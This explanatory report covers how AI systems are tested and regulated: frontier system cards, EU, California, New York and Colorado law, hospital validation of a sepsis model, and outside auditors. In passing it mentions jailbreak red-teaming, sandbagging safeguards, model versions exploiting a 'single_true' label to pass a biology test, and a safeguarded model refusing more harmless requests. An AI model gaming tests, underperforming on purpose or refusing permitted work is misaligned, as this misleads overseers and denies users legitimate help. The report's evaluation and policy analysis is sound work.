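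Irregular, a security lab that tested Astra for OpenAI, reported slightly different results. Astra solved 86 of the lab's 226 challenges in real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it never succeeded against a fully hardened target. A company that wanted to avoid the Critical label could have cited that failure. OpenAI gave more weight to its own experts' tests and accepted the label. This was the cautious choice, but it required judgment because the definition doesn't specify how many systems count as "many" or which count as "hardened".

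In tests of self-improvement, Astra solved 78% of 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research experiments. Many of these bugs had taken experienced researchers hours or days to solve. The result was below OpenAI's threshold for the High level, so it triggered no extra safeguards in that area.

### Deciding on release

After a model crosses a threshold, its developer needs to know whether the safeguards are good enough. OpenAI tested Astra's safeguards by attacking them, mainly with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. One part of this work used about 200,000 hours of computing on high-end chips. Old jailbreaks no longer produced working exploits, but automated searches found new jailbreaks that got the model to help with exploits. OpenAI responded by adding protections. Four outside firms then found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one.

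These tests also have to measure how often a model refuses harmless requests. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, found that Astra with its safeguards on refused 82.9% of the requests it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it answered 95.3% of harmless requests, down from 99%.

OpenAI dealt with part of this conflict by giving different users different versions. Astra completes about 2% of ordinary users' requests for a proof-of-concept exploit, a small program that shows a flaw is real, and 92% of such requests from approved security specialists. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a similar approach, with two products built on the same underlying model. Everyone can use Fable, while only vetted organisations can use Mythos, which has looser safeguards. The same capability tests can therefore inform more than one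 release decision.

At OpenAI, staff put the evidence on safeguards into an internal report. A Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, and the company's leadership judged the safeguards sufficient for release. The public gets a summary that leaves out details that might help attackers. It discloses some gaps, including that the monitor for misbehaviour can miss things or step in too late. But OpenAI has not published a measure of "sufficient", so outsiders can check the test results but not whether they justified release.

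### Thresholds that move

A threshold restrains a company only if the company would have acted differently on a worse result. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy distinguishes CB-1 models, which could help people make known chemical or biological weapons, from CB-2 models, which could help them make new ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 puts it at CB-1, partly because the model still had several of the weaknesses that had kept an earlier model out of CB-2. This comparison is sensible evidence, but it doesn't establish how capable a model must be to count as CB-2.

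In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) raised this problem about Anthropic's next release. In one exercise, experts worked on difficult scientific scenarios with the model's help. Graders estimated that reproducing the results without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5, although no submission scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agreed that the model was not CB-2 but asked what higher estimate would have made it CB-2.

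The two disagreed more sharply about AI research. In September, Anthropic had supported its decision on Opus 5.5 by reporting that AI had not caused a sustained doubling in the pace of development. In November, according to Mowshowitz, the testing organisation METR put the speed-up inside Anthropic at about 1.9 times, and possibly as high as 3. METR and Anthropic may not have measured the same thing. If they did, METR's best estimate was just under a doubling, and its range of plausible values extended above it. A test can't settle such a case, so the outcome depends on whether the company's rules call for releasing or holding back when the evidence is uncertain.

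Companies also revise their thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists changes to its thresholds for automated AI research and for new chemical and biological weapons. A revision may be an improvement if the old threshold measured the wrong thing. But companies have the strongest incentive to revise a threshold just as their models approach it, so readers need to see the old version, the new one and the reason for the change.

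### Testing again after release

Astra's system card changed six times in its first four weeks. On September 22, OpenAI corrected the model's scores on HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions, because it had run the test with the wrong settings. It also added results for two related models, and a week later it added an appendix on a new agent product built on Astra. A hospital using a saved copy of the original card would have had the wrong medical scores.

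OpenAI warns readers that scores generally shouldn't be compared across its system cards, because it keeps changing its test questions, graders and policies. So readers who want to see whether models are getting safer mostly have to rely on the comparisons the company chooses to rerun.

A developer may also revise its risk assessment after incidents. In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk due to misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low" because of greater uncertainty after the disclosure of incidents during cybersecurity evaluations.

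### The EU's duty to evaluate

OpenAI and Anthropic wrote the rules described so far for themselves, but EU law requires some of the same steps. The AI Act covers any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based, according to the text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

The European Commission's *Article 53* requires providers of general-purpose models to document how they tested the model and what the results were, and to give this to the AI Office or a national authority on request. Providers of open-source models are exempt unless the model poses systemic risk. The article doesn't list tests that a provider must run, so a company that tested little can comply with a short document.

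A model poses systemic risk if its capabilities are among the most advanced and it could do serious harm across the EU, such as to public health, security or fundamental rights. The EU AI Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Article 55(1)(a) requires providers to evaluate these models using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*. Providers must also conduct and document adversarial testing (red-teaming) to find and reduce systemic risks. The duty has applied since August 2, 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*.

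It is hard for a protocol to be both standard and state of the art, as that wording requires. Developers quickly discard tests of dangerous abilities, as Astra's system card shows, so a protocol may no longer be state of the art by the time it becomes standard.

#### The Code of Practice

The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, is meant to make the duty workable. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, but Meta refused. The Safety and Security chapter, which is for models with systemic risk, requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people.

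The chapter sets standards for evaluations but lets the developer choose the tests. For each risk, the developer must use methods that are at least state of the art and do open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. The evaluations must be valid and reproducible. Evaluators need enough time, computing power and access to bring out the model's full abilities, and they must guard against the model deliberately underperforming. They must also test whether the safeguards work. In many cases, outside evaluators take part. Developers must also run lighter tests at set points during development.

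Before any of this, the developer writes a framework that defines levels of risk, mainly in terms of what a model can do, and explains how it will decide whether a risk is acceptable. It then applies the framework to each model and sets out the outcome in a Model Report, which contains:

- a description of the model and how it behaves
- the reasons for considering the risks acceptable, and the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold
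- the results of the evaluations, with randomly chosen examples of the model's inputs and outputs
- the safeguards, and any reports from outside evaluators

The AI Office receives the report by the time the model goes on the market. A developer acting in good faith can send an interim version and deliver the rest within 15 working days. The developer must update the report if something seriously undermines the report's reasoning, and normally at least every six months for its most capable models. The public gets at most a summary, and only where publication is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk. A Model Report should therefore answer Mowshowitz's question of what result would have changed the decision, though only the AI Office is sure to read the answer.

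Official European standards, once they exist, will give companies that follow them a legal presumption of compliance, but following the Code does not. Under *Article 55*, a provider that follows neither must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance".

### Disclosure laws in California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its main duties fall on large frontier developers, those that also have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks, what thresholds they use, how they decide on release, and how they use outside evaluators. With each new frontier model, they must publish a transparency report that summarises the risk assessments they made under the framework and their results.

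SB 53 requires companies to follow their own frameworks but doesn't prescribe a test. If a company's framework promises to test whether every model can help with biological weapons, the company breaks the law by skipping the test. Companies can respond by promising less. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a company may break the law if it misreports the results of a test for that risk.

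One requirement in SB 53 applies even before a model is released. Large frontier developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. Under such a rule, the state could have learned about a model like Astra while only its developer was using it.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 was stronger than California's SB 53. It would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it would have made developers keep records detailed enough for others to repeat their tests. Governor Hochul signed it that December on condition that the legislature bring it closer to SB 53. Like SB 53, the amended act relies on published frameworks and transparency reports. But it gives developers only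 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California usually allows 15 days.

### High-risk systems

The AI Act treats high-risk systems more like other regulated products. Recruitment is a high-risk use under the Act. If the company with the CV-screening tool sells it in the EU, the company must manage the tool's risks for as long as the tool is in use. Before sale, it must test the tool against measures and thresholds it has set in advance to suit the tool's purpose. The tool must also be accurate, robust and secure enough for that purpose.

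The Act doesn't specify whether 90% accuracy is enough. The company would have to decide this before seeing the result, and lowering the threshold afterwards would show in its records. Its technical documentation must include dated and signed test reports. The company must also state the tool's accuracy in the instructions for use, even if it already advertises the figure.

The final step is the conformity assessment. For most listed uses, including recruitment and credit scoring, the provider checks its own quality system and documentation, then signs a declaration that the system complies. Biometric systems are the only listed use that can need an outside body, and they need one when standards are missing or the provider has applied only part of a standard, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 43* shows. A provider that applies the official standards in full can choose to assess itself.

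AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, goes through the assessment that those laws require. The assessment often involves an outside body, but some product laws let manufacturers rely on official standards instead, and manufacturers keep that option when they add high-risk AI.

#### The delay

None of these duties for high-risk systems applies yet. Most were due to apply on August 2, 2026, but a few days before that date the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. They now start on December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. Lawmakers said they postponed the duties because the technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the authorities and assessment bodies. Without standards, a provider would have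 had to guess what level of accuracy or robustness an authority would accept.

The delay will have a lasting effect because the rules mostly exempt systems already on the market. If the CV company first sells its tool before December 2, 2027, it can keep selling it without meeting the new requirements, unless it significantly changes the design. Providers whose systems are intended for public authorities, however, have until August 2030 to comply. The exemption gives companies a reason to launch early and then avoid major changes, perhaps including ones that would make the tool fairer.

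The laws compare as follows:

| Rule | Must the developer test? | Who gets the results? | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 53 (all general-purpose models) | No specific test; it must document its testing | Authorities, on request | August 2025 |
| AI Act, Article 55 (systemic risk) | Yes, including adversarial testing | AI Office, in a Model Report if the developer follows the Code | August 2025 |
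| SB 53 | Only as its own framework promises | The public, in summary; a state office for internal use | January 2026 |
| RAISE Act | Only as its own framework promises | The public, in summary | January 2027 |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Yes, against thresholds set in advance | The provider's own files, open to authorities; an outside body in some cases | December 2027 or August 2028 |

### How much developers disclose

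Astra's system card is much more detailed than what most companies publish. The 2025 *Foundation Model Transparency Index*, from researchers at Stanford and other universities, scored 13 companies on 100 questions about their data, models and products. The average was 40, down from 58 a year earlier. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Some of the fall comes from tougher questions and a different set of companies, so the differences between companies in a single year are better evidence than the change in the average.

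In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues examined 186 reports that developers published with their models and 183 evaluations that appeared after release. The developers' reporting on social effects was sparse and often superficial, and their reporting on bias and environmental impact had declined over time. Academics and nonprofits covered bias and harmful content better, but they can't supply facts that only the developer has, such as where its data came from. In interviews, developers said such disclosures often got low priority unless customers or regulators wanted them.

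Public information about safety testing is especially scarce for AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. The *2025 AI Agent Index* covers 30 prominent agents. It found no published results from the developer's own safety tests for 25 of them, and no information about testing by anyone else for 23.

These studies measure what companies publish, so they can't distinguish a company that tests thoroughly in private from one that doesn't test at all. They also mostly describe the period before SB 53 took effect. If developers respond to legal demands as the interviews suggest, disclosure about catastrophic risks should improve. Disclosure about bias may not, since SB 53 doesn't cover bias and it isn't one of the Code's four compulsory risks.

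### The dispute over fixed tests and public detail

Developers' main objection to writing tests into law is that tests go out of date. Anthropic made this argument in July 2025, when it called for transparency rules and warned against rigid government standards for evaluation. Astra's system card includes examples that support it. OpenAI dropped two of its older cybersecurity tests because its models had become too good at them. It is also retiring a biology test in which the model had to pick out working proteins from a set of five. The test was meant to hide how many of the five worked, but a label in the software included the phrase "single_true", and some early versions of the model worked out what it meant. A law that named these tests would require companies to keep running them even though they are no longer useful.

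This is a good argument against naming specific tests in a law, but a weaker one against requiring testing. The rule that a company must set its threshold before it tests would have suited the old tests as well as the new ones, and so would a rule that it must correct for refusals. The Code and the high-risk rules are mostly written at this level of generality. Because such rules are vague, a company can't be sure in advance that a regulator will accept its methods. When Meta refused to sign the Code, it complained that the Code created legal uncertainty and included measures that went beyond the AI Act.

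Cost is a more serious objection for small companies than for large ones. A start-up that sells one hiring tool may struggle to pay for the documentation the EU requires, while a developer with revenue above $500 million can more easily afford it. Lawmakers cited the burden of compliance when they passed the Digital Omnibus.

Developers also argue that publishing too much would help attackers. OpenAI withholds its detailed weapons scenarios, parts of its safeguards, and the names of products with unfixed flaws, and few people would want it to publish these. But the Code lets a regulator read such material in confidence, and SB 53 lets companies black out sensitive passages if they describe what they removed and why. Much of what critics ask for, such as the score that would have stopped a release, seems unlikely to help an attacker.

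Secrecy also makes mistakes in tests harder to find, and confidential reports don't remove this problem because a regulator's staff can't catch every mistake. OpenAI discovered that the public grading program for SEC-bench Pro, a test of how well models find software flaws, was marking some answers incorrectly. It improved the method and told the test's maintainer. It could do this because the program was open to inspection, unlike the tests that OpenAI keeps private.

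## How deployers test AI where it is used

A developer tests a system on cases it has chosen. A hospital, bank or employer that buys the system needs to know how the system performs on its own patients, customers or applicants. To find out, the buyer has to do a local validation, which tests the system with the buyer's own data, users and workflow.

The best-known example concerns sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals used a model from Epic, a large US supplier of electronic health records, that recalculated each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Wong and colleagues compared the model's scores with what happened in 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. They left out stays on wards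 where staff saw the alerts, because an alert can lead to treatment that changes the outcome.

Their main measure was the AUC, the probability that the model scores a random patient who develops sepsis higher than a random patient who doesn't. Guessing gets 0.5. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63. At an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range, the results were:

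- Sepsis cases that triggered an alert: 843 ÷ 2,552 = 33%
- Alerts for patients who developed sepsis: 843 ÷ 6,971 = 12%
- Patients without sepsis who triggered no alert: 29,775 ÷ 35,903 = 83%

Of the patients it flagged correctly, only 183 had not received antibiotics in time. Those were the patients an alert could have helped most.

Most of the gap may come from which scores were counted, rather than from differences in Michigan's patients. When the researchers also counted scores from the three hours after sepsis began, the AUC rose to about 0.80, close to Epic's figure. The model seems to have been much better at detecting sepsis that had already started than at predicting it. A hospital that wanted early warning could not have learned this from the developer's AUC alone.

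The study covers one health system and an old version of the model. Epic later overhauled it and, according to a 2022 report by the health news site STAT, advised hospitals to train the new version on their own data before using it.

### Why results differ between sites

The people a model is used on may differ from one site to another. Suppose two hospitals use the same model, which catches 33% of sepsis cases and raises no alert for 83% of patients without sepsis. If 20% of patients at the first hospital develop sepsis, about one alert in three is right. If only 2% do at the second, about one in 26 is right, and nurses there would soon learn to ignore the alerts.

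The same data may also mean different things in different places. One hospital orders a blood test for everyone, while another orders it only when a doctor is already worried. At the second hospital, having a result at all is a sign of illness, and a model trained there may rely on that. Employers have a similar problem with CVs, which follow different conventions in different countries.

The third difference is workflow. An accurate alert is useless if it reaches someone too busy to respond. Adams and colleagues (2022) studied a different sepsis system, TREWS, at five hospitals. Among 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the system flagged before they received antibiotics, the adjusted death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. The study wasn't randomised, and clinicians who respond quickly may give better care in other ways. But it suggests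 that the benefit depends on what staff do with the alert, which no developer can measure before the system is in use.

The stakes affect how many mistakes a deployer can accept. An employer that uses a CV-screening tool to decide which applications to read first can accept more mistakes than one that uses it to reject applicants.

For these reasons, some commenters told the NTIA that regulators should concentrate on deployers. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, argued that deployers make the most important decisions about how algorithms affect society. The NTIA's *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024) concluded that both developers and deployers should be accountable for a system, because developers know things about it that deployers can't, and some risks appear only in use.

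### The deployer's steps

Deployers vary in how much they do, but a thorough one goes through six steps:

| Step | What the deployer does | Record it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the documentation | Compares the developer's tests and warnings with its own plans | A list of gaps, with the vendor's answers |
| Local validation | Runs the system on its own cases | A test plan and results, including results by group |
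| Impact assessment | Works out whom the system may harm and what to do about it | A written assessment and a decision on whether to go ahead |
| Trial with staff | Lets a few people use the system in real work | A log of outputs, staff decisions and overrides |
| Monitoring | Checks performance and complaints over time | Regular figures, system logs and a history of updates |
| Reporting back | Tells the developer, and sometimes an authority, about failures | Incident reports and the developer's replies |

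#### Reading the developer's documentation

The EU's AI Act gives deployers of high-risk systems a good starting point. Under the European Commission's *Article 13*, the instructions for use must state the system's purpose, the accuracy the provider found in testing, and any known circumstances that may change it. They must explain how people should oversee the system and, where relevant, how to collect and interpret its logs. Results for particular groups and specifications for the input data are required only "when appropriate", so an employer with many older applicants would have to check whether the provider had included results by age.

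Many deployers buy from a company that has built its product on someone else's general-purpose model. Article 53 of the Act requires the model's provider to give these companies enough documentation to understand what the model can and can't do. The documentation must at least cover items such as intended tasks, technical integration and training data, but the Act doesn't expressly list test results. A company building a high-risk system can ask for more, because the Act requires it to have a written agreement with its suppliers on the information and technical access it needs. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose model.

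A deployer that changes a system's purpose and so becomes its provider needs even more from the original provider. That provider must normally hand over technical documentation, disclose known failure modes and give access for testing, according to the amended text of the Act in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*. But it has no such duty if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A chatbot company can specify this in its terms of use. An employer that ignores those terms and uses the chatbot to rank applicants takes on a provider's duties without a right to the evidence it would need to meet them.

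#### Local validation

A deployer should test the system on recent cases, in the order they arrived, including those with missing information. Before looking at the results, it should decide what counts as a correct answer and what result would be good enough. It can then run the system silently, with staff unable to see its scores. This keeps the scores from influencing the outcomes that the deployer will compare them with.

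Getting enough cases is often the hardest part. Suppose a hospital expects a model to catch about 33% of sepsis cases and wants to know the true figure to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence:

- Sepsis cases needed: 1.96² × 0.33 × 0.67 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 340
- Hospital stays needed, if 6.6% involve sepsis: 340 ÷ 0.066 ≈ 5,150

Michigan Medicine would collect that many stays in about six weeks. A small rural hospital with 1,000 stays a year would need about five years, by which time the vendor would probably have replaced the model. Results for each ethnic group would take even longer.

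Some deployers can't observe the right answer for the people they turn down. A bank learns whether a customer repays a loan only if it grants the loan, and an employer never finds out how well rejected applicants would have done the job. Both can check whether a system agrees with their past decisions, but if those decisions were biased, a system that copies the bias will score well.

#### Impact assessment

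Because an impact assessment starts with the people affected, it can reveal harms that nobody thought to test for. Even if a CV-screening tool is 95% accurate, the employer might find problems by asking what happens to applicants who can't use the online form, who hears complaints, and whether recruiters will have time to read rejected applications.

A deployer can write an assessment without learning anything. An assessment that lists "risk of bias" and offers "human oversight" as the response gives a regulator very little information. A better one would use the local validation results and state which result would make the deployer stop using the system.

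#### A trial with staff

A silent test can't show whether people will follow the system too readily or ignore it. A hospital can find out by switching on the alerts in a few wards and comparing those wards with similar ones that don't have the alerts. It would record how long treatment takes, how often staff override the system, and whether the staff or the system was right when they disagreed.

If staff very rarely override an AI system, the system may be excellent or they may have stopped checking it. Deployers can test this by giving staff some cases with known errors, as long as someone catches any errors the staff miss before they reach a real patient or applicant.

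#### Monitoring and reporting back

A system that does well in testing at launch may do worse later, because the developer updates the model, the deployer's customers change, or staff start using the system for something else. Monitoring is also harder than the first test, because the system now affects the outcomes it is tested against. If a sepsis alert leads a doctor to treat an infection early, the patient may never develop sepsis, and the alert will look like a false alarm.

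The NTIA wanted developers to tell deployers what a system is for, and deployers to tell developers how they had modified it and what effects it had. But a report of discrimination, like a candid self-assessment, may be used as evidence in court, and a hospital gains little by improving a vendor's product for other hospitals. Without such reports, each deployer has to find the same fault itself. The Michigan findings reached other hospitals because researchers published them in a medical journal, after Epic had sold the model widely.

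### How many deployers test, and what helps those that can't

Hospitals are the best-studied deployers. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong et al., 2025) analysed answers from 2,425 hospitals to a 2023 American Hospital Association survey. About 65% used predictive models, and 79% of those got models from the company that supplied their electronic health records. Of the hospitals using models, 61% had tested them for accuracy on data from their own health system, and 44% had tested them for bias.

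Hospitals were more likely to test AI if they had high operating margins, belonged to larger systems or built their own models. So the hospitals that depend most on a vendor's claims seem least able to check them.

A newer brief from the federal health IT office, *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI* (2025), reports that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI in 2024. Of these, about four in five said they evaluated it for accuracy and about three-quarters for bias. That looks like progress, but both surveys rely on hospitals' own accounts. Neither shows whether a hospital tested one model or all of them, how well it tested them, or whether it ever rejected a model because of the results.

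A deployer may be unable to test well because it lacks skill, data or access to the system. Small hospitals could solve the data problem by pooling their cases, though this brings back some of the differences between sites that local validation is meant to detect. A deployer without access to the model itself can still send it test cases and study the answers, if the contract allows it.

In 2025, Singapore's AI Verify Foundation and the government's media and technology regulator tried to supply the missing testing skill through the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which paired 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. Generative AI is harder to test than a sepsis score because its output, for example a summary of a medical report, can be wrong in many ways and seldom has one right answer to be compared with.

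The pilot's report advised deployers to start by deciding which risks matter in their setting, and warned them not to expect suitable test data to exist already. It also recommended testing the steps inside an application as well as its final output. For example, if a chatbot answers from a company's documents, the tester should check whether it found the right document. Many of the testers used one language model to grade another, and the report advised them to check the grades against human judgement.

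The pilot shows that outside testers can produce useful evidence for deployers in varied industries. But the participants volunteered, and the pilot had no comparison group, so it can't show that testing led to fewer failures in use. It also doesn't show that a small company could afford such help without a government programme to arrange it.

### Deployers' duties under the AI Act

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the duties of anyone who deploys a high-risk system in the EU. Like the provider's duties, they will apply from December 2027 or August 2028, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26* shows. Deployers must:

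- follow the instructions for use
- assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it
- make sure that any input data they control are relevant and sufficiently representative
- monitor the system, and keep the logs they control for at least six months
- tell people when the system makes or helps to make decisions about them, for most listed uses

Employers must also inform workers and their representatives before using such a system at work. Public authorities may not use a system that should be in the EU's database but isn't.

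If a deployer has reason to think that the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must stop using it and tell the provider or distributor and the authority. After a serious incident, it must immediately inform the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. These duties give developers the feedback the NTIA wanted, but mainly about serious problems, so a tool that does somewhat worse than advertised might never trigger a report.

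Article 26 requires deployers to monitor a system "on the basis of the instructions for use", which the provider writes, but it doesn't explicitly require local validation. If the instructions cover only monitoring for technical faults, the employer can probably comply without measuring how often the CV tool is wrong. Banks and other financial institutions meet the monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules in financial services law.

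#### Assessing effects on fundamental rights

Article 27 requires some deployers to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights, such as privacy and non-discrimination, before they first use it. The duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and anyone who uses AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. It applies only to the uses listed in the Act, not to AI that is high-risk only because it is part of a regulated product such as a medical device. Systems for running critical infrastructure are also exempt.

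A city council that screens CVs with AI would therefore need an assessment, but a private manufacturer using the same tool would not. A bank would need one for credit scoring but not for recruitment. Requiring more of public bodies makes some sense because people can't easily avoid the state, but an applicant rejected by a private employer is no better off than one rejected by a public employer.

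The assessment must describe:

- the process in which the deployer will use the system
- how long and how often it will use it
- the groups of people likely to be affected
- the specific risks of harm to them, taking the provider's information into account
- how people will oversee the system
- what the deployer will do if the risks materialise, including how it will handle complaints

The deployer uses a questionnaire from the EU's AI Office to send its results to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. It must update the information if its circumstances change, but Article 27 doesn't require it to wait for approval, publish the assessment or consult the people affected.

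The Act lets deployers reuse parts of the data protection assessments they already have to make under EU privacy law. In similar cases, they may also rely on earlier assessments, including the provider's. Relying on the provider's assessment is risky, because a provider can't know how a particular council handles complaints or how much time its staff have for oversight.

### Colorado's two laws

Colorado was the first US state to pass a broad law on AI in important decisions, but the state repealed the law before it took effect. The original act, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), covered decisions in areas such as jobs, loans, housing and health care. It required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, which is unlawful unequal treatment or effects resulting from the use of AI.

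Deployers would have had to run a risk management programme and assess each high-risk system's impact at least once a year, and within 90 days of a substantial modification. The assessment had to analyse the risk of discrimination and list any metrics used to evaluate performance. The act didn't prescribe a test, but it also required a yearly review to make sure that the system was not causing discrimination, which a deployer could hardly do without comparing results for different groups. The act exempted deployers with the equivalent of fewer than 50 full-time employees from these duties if they used the system as intended, didn't train it on their own data and passed on any impact assessment the developer had made.

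Under the 2024 act, if a deployer credibly reported that a system had caused discrimination, the developer had 90 days to tell the attorney general and every other deployer it knew of. Deployers that discovered discrimination had the same time to report it to the attorney general, according to a summary by the New Mexico Legislature.

Governor Jared Polis signed the 2024 act with reservations about its "complex compliance regime", and industry strongly opposed it. Lawmakers postponed it from February to June 2026. In April 2026, the AI company xAI sued to block it, and the attorney general agreed to delay enforcement. On May 14, Polis signed the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which replaced the act. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) confirms that the 2024 act will never take effect.

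The new law covers automated technology that "materially influences" important decisions from January 1, 2027. It differs from the old one mainly in what deployers have to know before they use a system:

| | 2024 act | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| Developer explains how it evaluated the system | Required | Not required |
| Developer discloses known limitations | Required | Required |
| Deployer assesses impact | At least yearly, except for some small deployers | Not required |
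| Deployer reports discrimination to the attorney general | Within 90 days | Not required |
| Deployer notifies people before a decision | Required | Required |
| After an adverse decision | Reasons, correction of data, appeal | Explanation within 30 days, correction of data, human review |

The human reviewer must have the authority to overturn the decision, consider the available primary evidence, and not default to the system's output. But deployers only have to offer this review to the extent that it is "commercially reasonable". Hospitals are largely exempt except as employers, so a Colorado hospital with a sepsis model would have to give its patients little more than a general notice that it uses advanced technologies.

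#### The case for each approach

The case for the new law is partly about cost. Under the 2024 act, an employer too large for the exemption would have had to write yearly assessments even of software that it hadn't built and might not be able to inspect. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) describes those duties as burdensome. The case is also one of principle. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) describes a shift from regulating the technology to regulating its real-world outcomes. An explanation and a new decision directly benefit a rejected applicant, while an impact assessment that is only filed away may help nobody.

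In *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), the privacy group EPIC objects that Colorado's new AI law drops important safety and testing requirements, exempts many of the industries likely to use such systems, and gives individuals no right to sue under it. The law does leave existing discrimination law in place, and it divides fault between developer and deployer in discrimination cases, which gives both some reason to test.

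The objection about testing seems right to the extent that discrimination is visible only in groups of decisions. If the CV tool selects 30% of one group and 21% of another, each rejected person sees only their own rejection, and a reviewer may reasonably uphold every one. Only someone who compares the two rates will notice the gap, and the new law doesn't require anyone to compare them. But individual review can correct errors unrelated to discrimination, such as a misread employment date, and a state could require both review and testing.

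How the new law works will depend on the attorney general's rules, which were still in draft in October 2026. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objected for the US Chamber of Commerce that the state had not estimated the cost to businesses and was leaving them too little time. The attorney general had offered to focus on "egregious and intentional violations", but the Chamber wanted a binding grace period. EPIC and two other consumer groups complained that the draft would let deployers avoid responsibility. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the law would need 0.4 of a full-time position, so few deployers are likely to face an investigation.

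California will take a third approach from the same day. Its new privacy rules require businesses to let people opt out of automated decisions or appeal to a human (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). A hiring tool is exempt from this requirement if it assesses only an applicant's ability to do the job, works for that purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. The exemption could encourage testing more effectively than a duty to write assessments, because an employer relying on it needs evidence that the tool works. But the rules cover only tools that make decisions without meaningful human involvement, so an employer can also avoid them by having a recruiter properly review each result.

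### Federal agencies as deployers

The US government has asked more of its own agencies than Colorado now asks of companies. In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the president, issued memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. It replaced President Biden's rules but kept many of their safeguards. Under the memo, AI is "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. AI that helps an agency decide who gets a benefit would normally qualify.

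Before using a high-impact AI system, an agency must test it under conditions that reflect real use and complete an impact assessment. The assessment covers the expected benefits, the quality of the data, the effects on privacy and civil rights, and the findings of a reviewer who wasn't involved in developing the system. Afterwards the agency must monitor the system, train the staff who run it, and give people affected a way to appeal. Agencies had until April 2026 to adopt these practices, and must stop using high-impact systems that don't comply.

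Under the memorandum, if a vendor won't give an agency access to its model or data, the agency can send the system queries and study the answers, or give the vendor test cases and get the results back. The first method is more reliable, because a vendor that runs the test itself could tune the system to the cases.

An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement in writing if meeting it would increase overall risk or seriously impede critical operations, and small pilots can be exempt. The agency has to report waivers to OMB and publish summaries of them. But the official who grants a waiver works for the agency that wants to use the system, and the memorandum gives people affected by the system no new right to challenge the waiver in court.

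## How independent evaluators and auditors check developers

In most of the checks described so far, the organisation that wants to build, sell or use a system also judges how well it works. Outside evaluators have less to lose from a bad result. They may also notice faults that the developer's staff have overlooked, because they use different methods and haven't spent months working on the product. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) argues that outside evaluators can expose blind spots and badly chosen thresholds. A company will also find it harder to publish only its best results if outsiders can rerun its tests.

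An AI developer owns almost everything an outside evaluator needs to check it. The value of an outside evaluation therefore depends heavily on what the developer lets the evaluator see and whether it can influence what the evaluator publishes.

### Who does the evaluating

A developer's internal evaluators know the system best and can test it earliest. The company can give them some independence by keeping them apart from the team that built the model, but they still answer to the executives who decide on the model's release.

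A contracted evaluator is an outside organisation that a developer hires, such as Irregular, the security lab that tested GPT-6 Astra for OpenAI. The evaluator's fee may not depend on what it finds, but an evaluator that hopes to test the next model has a reason to stay on good terms with the developer.

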